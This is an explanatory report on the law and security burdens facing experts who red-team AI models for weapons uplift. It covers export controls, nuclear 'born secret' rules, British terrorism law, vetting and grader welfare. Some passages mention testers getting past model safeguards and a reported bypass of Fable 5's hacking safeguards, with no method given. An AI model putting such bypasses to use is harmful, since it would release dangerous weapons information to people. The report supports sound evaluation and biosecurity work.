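Saving a model's reply, correcting it and emailing a report are ordinary steps in an uplift test, and each can be a regulated act. American law usually allows a domain expert to read a model's answer about a dangerous pathogen, but may forbid showing it to a foreign colleague without a licence. British terrorism law can make it a crime just to keep a copy of the answer. The law is simpler for illegal images of children, because a tester may commit a crime by generating one even if nobody else sees it.

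### What US export control covers

Two sets of American rules apply to weapons information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes.

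Both sets of regulations cover information as well as physical items. The EAR control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item, when it relates to certain items on a published list. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of proprietary information about producing Nipah virus or the toxin ricin. The ITAR have a similar category called "technical data".

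BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, called a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release can happen through a conversation, a written message or a look at the material, so a shared screen could be enough. Permanent residents and certain protected groups, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*.

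### An email from Washington to California

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a red-teamer in Washington, D.C., who emails evaluation results to a colleague in Palo Alto, California. Because the colleague is a British citizen, the law treats the email as an export to the United Kingdom if the results contain controlled information. That alone doesn't determine whether the red-teamer needs a licence. BIS's *Part 734* warns against confusing being "subject to the EAR" with needing one.

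Whether the EAR control a red-teamer's records depends first on their content. A spreadsheet showing that the model answered 62% of questions correctly doesn't explain how to grow a virus, so it is very unlikely to be controlled. A transcript containing a workable production method could be. The expert's notes may be more sensitive than the model's reply, because a flawed method is hard to classify as information needed to make something until someone corrects it. Graders in the Amazon and Nemesys Insights study were told not to explain errors in the attack plans, which probably reduced their legal risk as well as the danger of a leak.

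Emailing controlled content to a colleague in California is an export if the colleague is on a work visa, but not if they have a green card. For people with more than one nationality, only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency matters under the EAR, while the ITAR count every country where the person has ever been a citizen, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. Someone born an Iranian citizen who later became a British citizen would be British under the EAR, but both British and Iranian under the ITAR.

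The red-teamer then has to check whether this technology needs a licence for Britain. Britain belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate controls on chemical and biological materials. Before December 2023, BIS required a licence to send listed pathogen and toxin technology even to other members, as the Federal Register (2023) records. A rule that month removed the requirement for most of this technology. But BIS still requires a licence to send technology for producing two toxins to every destination, explicitly including Britain. The toxins are ricin and saxitoxin, as identified in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024).

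The table applies these rules to different versions of the email.

| What the email contains | Colleague in California | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores only | British, on a work visa | No |
| Published virology | British, on a work visa | No |
| Confidential method for producing Nipah virus | British, on a work visa | Usually not |
| The same method | South African, on a work visa | Yes, from BIS |
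| Confidential method for producing ricin | British, on a work visa | Yes, from BIS |
| Method for turning a pathogen into a military weapon | British, on a work visa | Yes, from the State Department |
| Any of these | British, with a green card | No |

The State Department has exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that these exclude controlled information about biological agents. The destination also doesn't protect a red-teamer who knows that the recipient is helping a weapons programme. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that "catch-all" rules have covered knowingly helping such programmes for more than 30 years, whatever the technology.

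### How keeping results confidential brings them under control

The EAR exclude published information, meaning information available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. They also exclude technology that arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication. BIS defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions.

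Weapons evaluators often withhold the details of a model's outputs, so they rarely qualify for either exclusion. Under the BIS rules, technology from a research project becomes subject to the EAR once the researcher or company decides to restrict it. A team that keeps a dangerous method confidential therefore has to control which colleagues see it. The EAR would no longer apply if the method were freely available online, but publishing it would be reckless and could break other laws.

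Evaluators could benefit from a BIS provision that treats research as intended for publication if it goes through voluntary US government review before publication and the researchers release it in line with that review. The provision would suit a university trial better than a developer's confidential test, since the developer may never intend to publish its transcripts.

A model's answer doesn't count as published just because the model was trained on public websites. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. A reply to one user also isn't available to the public, even if anyone can use the chatbot. The ITAR's definition of "public domain" is narrower than the EAR's of "published", so some material on the open internet may meet only the EAR's.

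### When the tester is the foreign national

Suppose a Canadian red-teamer working in the United States for an American company asks a model about ricin and receives a controlled production method. Disclosing the method to a foreign person may count as an export even if the information never leaves the country. Just Security argues that the developer is the exporter in such cases, because it decides who can use the model, while the user only receives the information. Civil liability under the export rules doesn't depend on fault, so the developer could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

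The red-teamer may still face some legal risk, because BIS also requires authorisation for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person", whether by using access information such as a password "or otherwise". BIS could argue that a foreign red-teamer who breaks a model's safeguards has caused such a release. That would be an aggressive reading, but the possibility is a good reason for employers to obtain any necessary licence before the test. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people.

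The Export Administration Regulations forbid US persons anywhere in the world to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that good-faith testing, such as getting a model to describe how to modify a pathogen, should not count as assistance. But they want the Bureau of Industry and Security to say so explicitly, because testers could otherwise fear prison for doing their job.

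### Do the controls make biosecurity testing worse?

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export controls hinder weapons evaluations. A licence can take a month or more, while developers try to finish evaluations within weeks. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign, so a company in a hurry may use only American testers, test less or take a legal risk. A single evaluation could need authorisations from two agencies for several people. Fixing the model could require further authorisations, since the people who build a filter may need to see the answers it has to block.

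Lehane (2025), writing to the White House for OpenAI, made a similar complaint. Lehane asked for BIS and the State Department to give general authorisation for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with vetted personnel, or to confirm that companies don't need authorisation. At least one large developer therefore considers the rules an obstacle, although OpenAI also benefits from lighter regulation. Neither Lehane nor Bloomfield and colleagues identify a test that a licence application delayed or stopped, so it is hard to tell how much testing the rules have prevented.

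The Just Security article argues that the agencies should pay more attention to what models tell ordinary users. It describes tests that the Law Reform Institute, a nonprofit, ran with a specialist who had classified military items for the State Department. The testers asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without trying to get around any safeguards. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category of military equipment. The institute kept the categories secret. The tests don't show how often models produce such information, and nobody built the equipment to check whether the answers were right.

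These positions are compatible. Khawam and Schnabel, who wrote the Lawfare article with Bloomfield, work at the institute that ran the tests. All three say liability for releasing controlled information to the public could encourage companies to test, as long as testing itself is legal. The government could therefore strictly limit the information users can get from a product while letting vetted evaluators share outputs with colleagues more freely. The current rules make no such distinction. The exclusions in BIS's Part 734, as they stood on 17 August 2026, do not mention AI safety testing.

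### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. This went much further than the ordinary deemed-export rule. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

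A red-teaming result apparently prompted the order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

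Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with Britain's AISI and others before release. Under the order, Anthropic would have needed a licence before AISI's British testers could use the model again. It would also have needed one before its own foreign employees could use the model to investigate the reported flaw.

Under the ordinary rule, whether the Washington email needs a licence depends on the information and the recipient's country. The June order instead applied to use of the models, whatever they wrote and whichever country the user came from, so a British tester would have needed a licence to use Fable 5 even for harmless requests.

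Mayer Brown considers both parts of this approach new. The Commerce Department had not previously treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS may not have had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

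On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department's letter mentioned deemed exports. The withdrawal did not exempt the models' outputs. If Fable 5 gives an American tester a controlled method for producing ricin, the tester still needs a licence to show it to a British colleague.

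Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known U.S. use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm advises companies to find out which foreign employees and contractors have access to such models, including through internal tools. An outside evaluator would need to do the same, because another order could bar its foreign staff from a model in the middle of a test.

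BIS issued a broader rule in November, but it deals with chips and data centres. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled some models' weights. None of the changes it announces would make it easier to share the results of a weapons evaluation.

### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

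The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes all Restricted Data secret from the moment it exists unless the government has declassified it, whereas ordinary government information becomes classified when an official decides that it should be. Restricted Data means data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, or the use of those materials to produce energy. Lawyers call the Act's rule the "born secret" doctrine, and it applies even if the person who worked something out never saw a government document.

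The “born secret” doctrine could also apply to an AI model's answer. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the explanation from public sources. They suggest that a model's weights could also be born secret if anyone can download them and extract the information. No court has ruled on either point.

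If a physicist without a security clearance is testing a model and receives what looks like a solution to a weapon-design problem, reading it is unlikely to be a crime. Under the Atomic Energy Act, acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only if the physicist intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Passing the answer on could more easily be a crime, because it is enough to have "reason to believe" that someone will use it for either purpose. The Act requires actual intent for receiving data, although Zhang and Henderson apply both standards to it.

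The physicist may also be unable to find out whether the answer is right, because a cleared expert who confirmed it could be disclosing Restricted Data to someone not authorized to have it. An uncleared team can therefore measure a model's willingness to discuss nuclear weapons more easily than its accuracy. Anthropic has worked around this since 2024 by having the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department, assess its models.

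Sharing the answer with a British colleague would be particularly risky. The Act's definition of the crime covers an advantage to "any foreign nation", with no exception for allies. A prosecutor would still have to prove what the physicist had reason to believe, and a report to a safety team trying to block the answer is poor evidence of a wish to help Britain's weapons programme. Separate Energy Department rules on technology for producing nuclear materials also require permission to export some nuclear information that is not secret.

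### The Progressive case

The main court decision on born-secret information came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public information and interviews. The government accepted that much of the science was public but argued that he had brought together concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, granted a preliminary injunction.

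The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeal court decided whether the injunction was constitutional. The case shows that a judge may stop publication of an independent synthesis of public facts, but it is weak authority for imprisoning anyone.

Zhang and Henderson worry that once the government had shown the article could be harmful, Judge Warren seemed to assume that the publisher had reason to believe it would injure the country. If another court reasoned this way, testers could hardly say that they hadn't recognised the danger, since finding dangerous answers is their job. But Morland wanted everyone to read the article, whereas a tester who reports an answer privately is usually trying to keep it from spreading. An independent tester who plans to post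 the transcript online to embarrass a developer is much closer to Morland's position, and the government could ask a court to block publication in advance.

### Britain's offence of collecting information useful to terrorists

Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information "likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. It is also an offence to possess a document containing such information or, since 2019, to view one over the internet. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant sympathised with terrorism.

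In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the offence covers only information that by its nature calls for an explanation. This excludes everyday information that a terrorist might find useful, such as a railway timetable. A model's detailed plan for a chemical weapon attack would probably qualify. A tester in London who saves the plan has made a record of it, and a grader who opens the file may commit the offence separately.

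Both would rely on the defence of reasonable excuse. The Act gives journalism and academic research as examples but does not limit the defence to them. Safety testing for a developer is not one of the examples, but a court would very probably accept it if the tester was following an agreed plan. Once a defendant has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In England and Wales, the Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent to a prosecution, which makes a case against an ordinary evaluator unlikely.

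The excuse has to be reasonable in the court's view, not just the defendant's. In *R v G*, a prisoner with schizophrenia said he had collected terrorist material to annoy prison staff, and the House of Lords held that this could not be a reasonable excuse. A volunteer who collects attack plans at home to see what a chatbot will say has a stronger excuse than that prisoner but a weaker one than an employee with written instructions. An employee's excuse may also weaken if they keep the files after the project ends.

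A successful defence may come only after a trial. Josh Walker, a student who had fought against Islamic State in Syria, was prosecuted under section 58 over a partial copy of a bomb-making manual. Walker said he had printed it for a role-playing game at university, and a jury acquitted him in 2017. Red-teamers can also explain the material they hold as role-play, and most have better documentation than Walker did, but this may not prevent a prosecution.

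### Laws against helping to make weapons

Several American laws punish people who help others make weapons of mass destruction, but they depend more on the person's purpose than section 58 does. One makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making such weapons while intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient intends to do so. A red-teamer who reports a model's answer to its developer has neither that intention nor that knowledge.

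The US federal biological weapons law forbids developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, and knowingly helping a foreign state or organisation to do so. It excludes protective work, genuine research and other peaceful purposes. This matters most for laboratory uplift tests, in which participants handle real biological materials and not just text. The chemical weapons law forbids helping anyone, in any way, to make or use a chemical weapon. Britain has similar laws, and also makes it a crime to disclose certain information about uranium enrichment.

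Good-faith evaluators should rarely break these laws, but someone who uses the job as cover could. The laws also give testers a reason to be careful about whom they help. Suppose a tester explains a model's mistakes to a stranger who claims to be a fellow researcher. Under the information law, this is not a crime if the tester doesn't know of a violent plan, but the tester would be at greater legal risk if the stranger had already described one.

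### Penalties and who bears them

The table gives the maximum penalties for an individual. The civil amounts are the 2025 figures for each violation.

| Law | Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EAR, civil | Unlicensed export, even by mistake | About $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| EAR, criminal | Wilful violation | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
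| ITAR, civil | Unlicensed export, even by mistake | About $1.27 million or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| ITAR, criminal | Wilful violation | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Atomic Energy Act | Acquiring or communicating Restricted Data with intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation | Life in prison |
| Atomic Energy Act | Communicating it with reason to believe it will have that effect | 10 years in prison |
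| US law on weapons information | Teaching or distributing it with the required intent or knowledge | 20 years in prison |
| US biological weapons law | Developing or possessing an agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly helping a state or group to do so | Life in prison |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Recording, possessing or viewing useful information without reasonable excuse | 15 years in prison |

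Export penalties can apply to the company, the employee who sent the information, or both. The company is more likely to be penalised for an honest mistake, since it decides who can see what and usually holds the licence. BIS can also bar a company or person from exporting, which could end a specialist's career in international research. An employer can often pay an employee's legal fees, but the employee would still have to serve any prison sentence.

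Individuals can bear the consequences of violating export-control laws. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on technology for military drones under an Air Force contract and let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student see controlled data. The university's export-control officer had warned him about the rules. A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in 2009. Prosecutors did not charge the university.

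Roth knew about the restrictions, so his case is weak evidence about the risk to a tester who misjudges whether a model's answer is controlled. It does show that people can go to prison for sharing information with members of their own team, and that an employer's warning may become evidence against the employee. Few biologists can classify an answer under the EAR and the ITAR by themselves, so testers would be safer if a specialist checked sensitive transcripts before anyone shared them.

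### Safe harbours for testers

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that each set of export rules include a safe harbour, which protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Approved organisations could then carry out biosecurity tests with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. The conditions might include screening staff, keeping records for the government, undergoing audits and working only with people from low-risk countries. Bloomfield and colleagues also want clear guidance and guaranteed response times for the licence applications that remain.

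This would help firms such as Nemesys Insights, which can afford audits. It would do less for a specialist from a country the government considers risky, and nothing for an independent researcher without an approved organisation. OpenAI's request for general authorisation has similar limits because it concerns companies and their vetted personnel. Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to address nuclear-related AI testing too, but neither agency can waive the Atomic Energy Act, so testers who might receive Restricted Data would need separate arrangements.

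*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue good-faith independent researchers who follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts for testing. These promises would remove a common obstacle for people who test for bias or abusive content. They would offer much less protection in a weapons test, because a developer can forgive a breach of its own terms but can't authorise an export or prevent a terrorism prosecution.

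Governments could protect independent testers who report a dangerous answer promptly through a secure channel, share it with nobody else and delete their copy when told to. The protection would need to exclude people who ask for more detail than they need to demonstrate the flaw, or anyone could claim to be testing while collecting a complete set of instructions. British prosecutors could offer similar protection without new legislation by publishing guidance on when AI safety testing counts as a reasonable excuse under section 58.

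## Security burdens, vetting and support for experts who handle weapons knowledge

An export licence or a safe harbour can legally allow an expert to read a dangerous answer, but an employer still has to decide whether to trust that person with it. Governments usually investigate the expert, then restrict where they work, whom they talk to and what they publish. Researchers outside government more often make the test less dangerous, so they can admit people they know little about.

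### Clearance and residence rules

In 2026 UK AISI advertised for a virologist to design tests of what AI models can do with pathogens. The advert, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, makes the appointment conditional on Security Check clearance, the usual level for secret material. The virologist must also go through Developed Vetting (DV), the level for top secret material, and keep the clearance to keep the job. Someone who ran up large debts could therefore lose the clearance, and with it the job, even if their scientific work was excellent.

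The Ministry of Defence Police, whose recruits go through the same national system, describe what vetting officers examine. A Security Check involves credit checks and searches of criminal and security records. Developed Vetting (DV) adds detailed questionnaires and more questions about money, and includes a long interview that can cover drinking, drugs, sexual behaviour and mental health. Officers also consider relationships, civil servants' public posts online, and personal matters that someone could use against the applicant.

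Applicants must also have lived in Britain for long enough, and AISI's published rules conflict on how long that is. The virologist advert puts the usual requirement for DV at around ten years. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, which covers the whole chemical and biological team, requires five of the last ten years, including at least twelve months in a row. UK AISI's careers page gives ten years or more. A chemist who has lived in Britain for six of the past ten years would meet the Chem Bio requirement but perhaps not the other two, and may decide not to apply. This could affect British scientists returning from American laboratories as well as foreign scientists.

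The virologist advert allows applicants of any nationality, although the form asks whether they are citizens of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, five countries that share intelligence closely. An older AI Safety Institute advert, reposted on a jobs site, reserved a post leading research on biology and chemistry models for UK nationals, so the rule may vary by post. In the United States, normally only citizens can hold a security clearance, so classified American tests would still exclude most of the foreign biosecurity experts whom Bloomfield and colleagues want to involve, even if the export rules changed.

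### Secure rooms, travel and lifelong secrecy

Clearance makes someone eligible to see secret material, but they also need a reason to see each part of it. Agencies divide sensitive projects into compartments so that few people know the whole. In a room approved for top secret work, staff leave their phones and smartwatches outside and can't take notes home. A biologist grading an AI model's answers there can't check a paper on their own laptop or ask a friend at another university whether a method would work.

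The restrictions also affect private life. Americans with clearance have to report foreign holidays in advance, as well as close or continuing contact with foreigners. This routine requirement would be unusually burdensome for a virologist whose collaborators, former students and friends live in a dozen countries. AISI lets its staff occasionally work remotely from abroad, but someone testing models for weapons knowledge probably can't take classified work along.

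The duty of secrecy continues after the job ends. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency for review. In 1980 the US Supreme Court made Snepp hand over the earnings, although the government did not argue that the book contained secrets. A scientist who advises on AI tests may sign a narrower agreement. But a scientist who later writes about a pathogen from a classified test could plausibly struggle to show that an idea came from published papers and not from the test.

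AISI promises its virologist opportunities to publish, and looks for someone who can make "sound trade-offs between openness, security, pace and scientific rigour". It does not say who reviews a paper or how long the review takes, which an early-career scientist would want to know before accepting the job.

### How governments and developers divide the work

A developer can leave the most dangerous knowledge with people who already have clearance, as Anthropic did in testing Claude for nuclear risks. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic says that after a year of red-teaming by NNSA staff, the two organisations started developing safeguards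 together.

The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was 96% accurate. The team tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked its judgments. This arrangement let Anthropic's engineers build the classifier without learning how to design a weapon, which reduced the number of people who needed clearance. The government's experts still had to read whatever the models produced, and could discuss little of it with the people using their results.

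NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency, would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it models with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

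The centre has since changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* puts it in charge of unclassified evaluations, including those on biosecurity and chemical weapons, and has it coordinate with defence, energy and intelligence bodies. NIST does not specify which evaluators need clearance. It also doesn't explain what happens when an unclassified test produces an answer that turns out to be classified, which would put an uncleared expert in a difficult position.

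Companies often hire specialist contractors to test their models. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) lists three. ActiveFence, which has more than 150 experts, wrote over 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. A team from Deloitte probed further into questions that had drawn potentially concerning answers, which improves the test but leads the experts towards the most sensitive material. Nemesys Insights runs uplift tests for several technology companies and research organisations.

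Amazon chose its partners for their standing in the industry, their contribution to standards and their red-teaming for other developers. Those criteria apply to firms and don't cover how a firm vets the people it assigns. A few specialists who work for several developers also gradually learn the weaknesses of each company's models, which makes them more useful to employers and to spies.

### One set of attack plans from drafting to storage

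The Amazon and Nemesys study records in unusual detail how many people handle one set of test material. Besides the scenarios, the organisers sent participants a completed sample plan to show how much technical detail they wanted. Whoever wrote it had deliberately produced an attack plan, and could no longer control every copy once more than 500 people had received it.

Participants typed their plans into a form in a shared online workspace. They knew the model only as "FarSite", a false name that hid the developer's identity. Their 6,829 conversations with it contained 27,766 prompts and replies, all of which someone had to store. Facilitators checked each plan, and after a second check, staff uploaded it to a separate platform for grading. By then, several people besides the writer might have had access to the plan.

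The graders' workload was uneven. Gupta and colleagues list 46 technical and 32 operational experts, 78 in all, but give the total as 67. The difference of 11 is the number of nuclear experts, who were largely the same people as the 11 radiological experts. The average workloads below assume that these two groups were identical and count only the two readings of each kind that every plan received.

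| Graders | Number | Plans to cover | Average plans read by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 12 | 182 | 30 |
| Biological | 12 | 184 | 31 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 | 343 | 62 |
| Operational, all domains | 32 | 709 | 44 |

The radiological and nuclear experts read about twice as many attack plans as the chemists and biologists. Few people have these skills, so an employer can't easily reduce how much each expert reads by hiring more of them. Clearance requirements would make the shortage worse.

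The developer's retest of the corrected model produced more plans to grade. Gupta and colleagues do not say how long the plans were kept, who could open them or whether they were destroyed. They also describe no ethics review and no background checks on participants or graders. They recorded applicants' citizenship, but the vetting they describe concerned knowledge of the subject. Amazon and Nemesys may have taken precautions that the paper does not mention.

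Poor storage of project files is a danger to contractors. In June 2025 reporters found that Scale AI had left thousands of pages of project documents open to anyone with the link, including some that listed contractors' private email addresses. If attack plans were exposed in the same way, a grader could be suspected of leaking them, or the files could reveal who has the relevant expertise. A log of who opened each file and a written record of its deletion would protect the expert as well as the public.

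Publishing the results could also reveal sensitive details or identify the graders. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports and give them to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, which then vouches for the report. This allows outside scrutiny, but another organisation then has to guard the material. The paper also recommends that reports describe the graders. In a field with eleven graders, listing qualifications and past employers could identify someone, so developers could describe the group as a whole.

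### Safeguards in the 153-novice trial

Hong and colleagues list no criminal-record check or security interview among their requirements for participants, although half of the novices used AI models without safety classifiers. Applicants had to be adults with good enough English to follow safety instructions, and could have no more than two weeks' experience in the main techniques. The team excluded anyone who could not complete the safety training or refused to follow the rules. Participants gave written consent and received hourly pay. They could leave without losing pay for time worked, though a bonus for finishing gave them a reason to stay.

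The team relied mainly on making the tasks safe. An independent ethics board approved the protocol, and the trial had a biosafety committee. Participants worked with human cells that had tested negative for pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that does not cause disease. The tasks were also biologically unconnected, so someone who completed all five had practised the techniques without assembling a dangerous virus.

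An unfiltered model could still have answered questions about real pathogens. Participants could use the models only on the study's laptops and phones, and the team blocked email and messaging. The team also recorded chats, searches, documents and screen time for eight weeks, which made misuse easier to notice but considerably reduced participants' privacy. Participants used pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf", mainly to stop the assessors from learning who had used AI.

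Skipping background checks seems reasonable for the novice trial. Most participants were undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects, and universities teach students similar techniques without vetting them. Skipping checks would be harder to defend in a trial where experienced scientists tried to design new weapons. One of the novice trial's organisers expects studies of expert teams to need more oversight and to have more trouble recruiting (METR, 2026). The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The organiser considers a shortage of capable staff a bigger obstacle than money, and strict vetting would leave even fewer people available.

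The safeguards for staff are less clear. Finding where the models gave wrong advice can mean reading hundreds of pages of conversations, so an analyst may see more unfiltered output than any single participant. Hong and colleagues do not describe vetting or psychological support for these analysts. Data collection and follow-up ended on the last day of the trial, so nobody measured whether the experience affected participants later.

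*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends formal ethics review even for privately funded studies that may not legally need it. This would help participants, but a board would need to ask about graders specifically, because ethics boards usually protect research subjects and graders normally count as staff. Scale AI describes a simpler precaution in another study of novices, which ran entirely on computers so that nobody handled biological material.

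### Spies, criminals and harassers

It is unclear whether anyone has targeted AI weapons evaluators because of their work, and employers would have good reasons to keep an attempt quiet. The best-documented cases involve people in similar jobs. In January 2021 Google reported that North Korean hackers had posed as fellow researchers to befriend people who look for software flaws, then sent some of them infected files. AI evaluators are plausible targets for the same trick because they too know about weaknesses that companies have not yet fixed.

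Spies also recruit through ordinary job adverts. Jun Wei Yeo, who pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence, set up a fake consulting firm, advertised jobs and received more than 400 CVs, many from people with security clearances. He paid some Americans to write reports. A biologist who grades model outputs part-time and consults for other clients could easily receive a similar offer and might not recognise it as an attempt to recruit a spy.

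Vetting can put experts at risk. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Investigators collect details of debts, relatives and past drug use partly to find out who is vulnerable to blackmail, and the theft gave the hackers the same details.

Harassment of virologists who appear in public is well documented. In 2021, the journal *Nature* surveyed scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19. About 15% of the 321 who replied had received death threats, though scientists with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. That year the Belgian virologist Marc Van Ranst spent weeks in a safe house after a heavily armed soldier who had threatened him went missing. Anonymous graders are much less exposed than scientists on television, but an expert named on a controversial AI safety report could face similar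 harassment.

### Do personnel reliability programmes work?

Clearance investigators mostly examine a person's past, while personnel reliability programmes keep checking whether people are still fit to work with nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. In the US Energy Department's programme, staff need a high-level clearance and have a medical and psychological assessment every year. They also have reviews by their supervisors and random drug and alcohol tests, and must report worrying behaviour by colleagues.

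American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must assess people's suitability before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. The FBI separately checks everyone for legal disqualifications, which include certain criminal charges, illegal drug use and ever having been committed to a mental institution.

Such programmes remove many people, but the harm they prevent is hard to measure. In the mid-1970s the US Defense Department removed about 5,000 people a year from nuclear weapons duties, roughly 4% of those in its programme, for reasons that included drug use, drinking and mental illness. Nobody knows how many of them would have caused an accident or stolen anything.

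The strongest argument for these programmes is the case of Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory. The FBI concluded that he sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts found that his psychiatric history should have kept him out of the laboratory, and that the Army could have discovered it. Ivins died in 2008 without a trial, and a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove the FBI's case. If the FBI was right, following up existing records might have done more good than new tests.

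In 2009 a US government advisory board on biosecurity found little evidence that reliability programmes stop dangerous insiders, too little to justify a new national programme for pathogen research. One difficulty is that such people are extremely rare. If one of 10,000 scientists were planning an attack, a test that wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would flag about 100 harmless scientists and might still miss the attacker.

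Security rules burden science as well as individual researchers. Beatrice Dias and others at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2010 that tighter American rules had made research on anthrax and Ebola two to five times as expensive per published paper. Government funding for this research had also jumped after the 2001 attacks, which could explain part of the increase. Some able scientists may also choose other subjects to avoid discussing their medical history with an employer.

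Reliability programmes would fit AI evaluation only partly. Cancelling a scientist's key card ends their access to a laboratory, but an employer cannot remove what an expert has already read, so checks before the first exposure and limits on how much each person sees should matter more than later monitoring. Requiring staff to report colleagues could also do harm, because a grader who is having nightmares about attack plans may be afraid to tell the only people allowed to hear about them.

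### Counselling, legal help and career credit

Ahmad and colleagues do not explain how the mental health resources they recommend could help someone who isn't allowed to describe what they have read. AISI's virologist advert lists pension contributions, parental leave and money for training, but no counselling or legal help, although civil servants usually have access to a general counselling service. Some AISI staff have reportedly received counselling, but it is unclear whether their counsellors had clearance.

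Since 1987, staff at Britain's intelligence agencies have been able to take worries about their work to an independent Staff Counsellor, a senior outsider cleared to hear the details. Someone in a similar role could help a chemist who feels guilty about having written a realistic attack scenario.

Experts may also avoid counselling because they fear losing their security clearance. The US Defense Department made about 5.4 million clearance decisions between 2012 and 2020. Nearly 100,000 of these involved psychological issues, and officials refused or withdrew clearance solely on those grounds in 62 (about 0.06%). The 62 cases don't include people who lost clearance for a related reason, such as heavy drinking, or those who were too worried to seek help. Employers could still reduce that worry by telling staff how rarely people lose clearance for psychological reasons alone.

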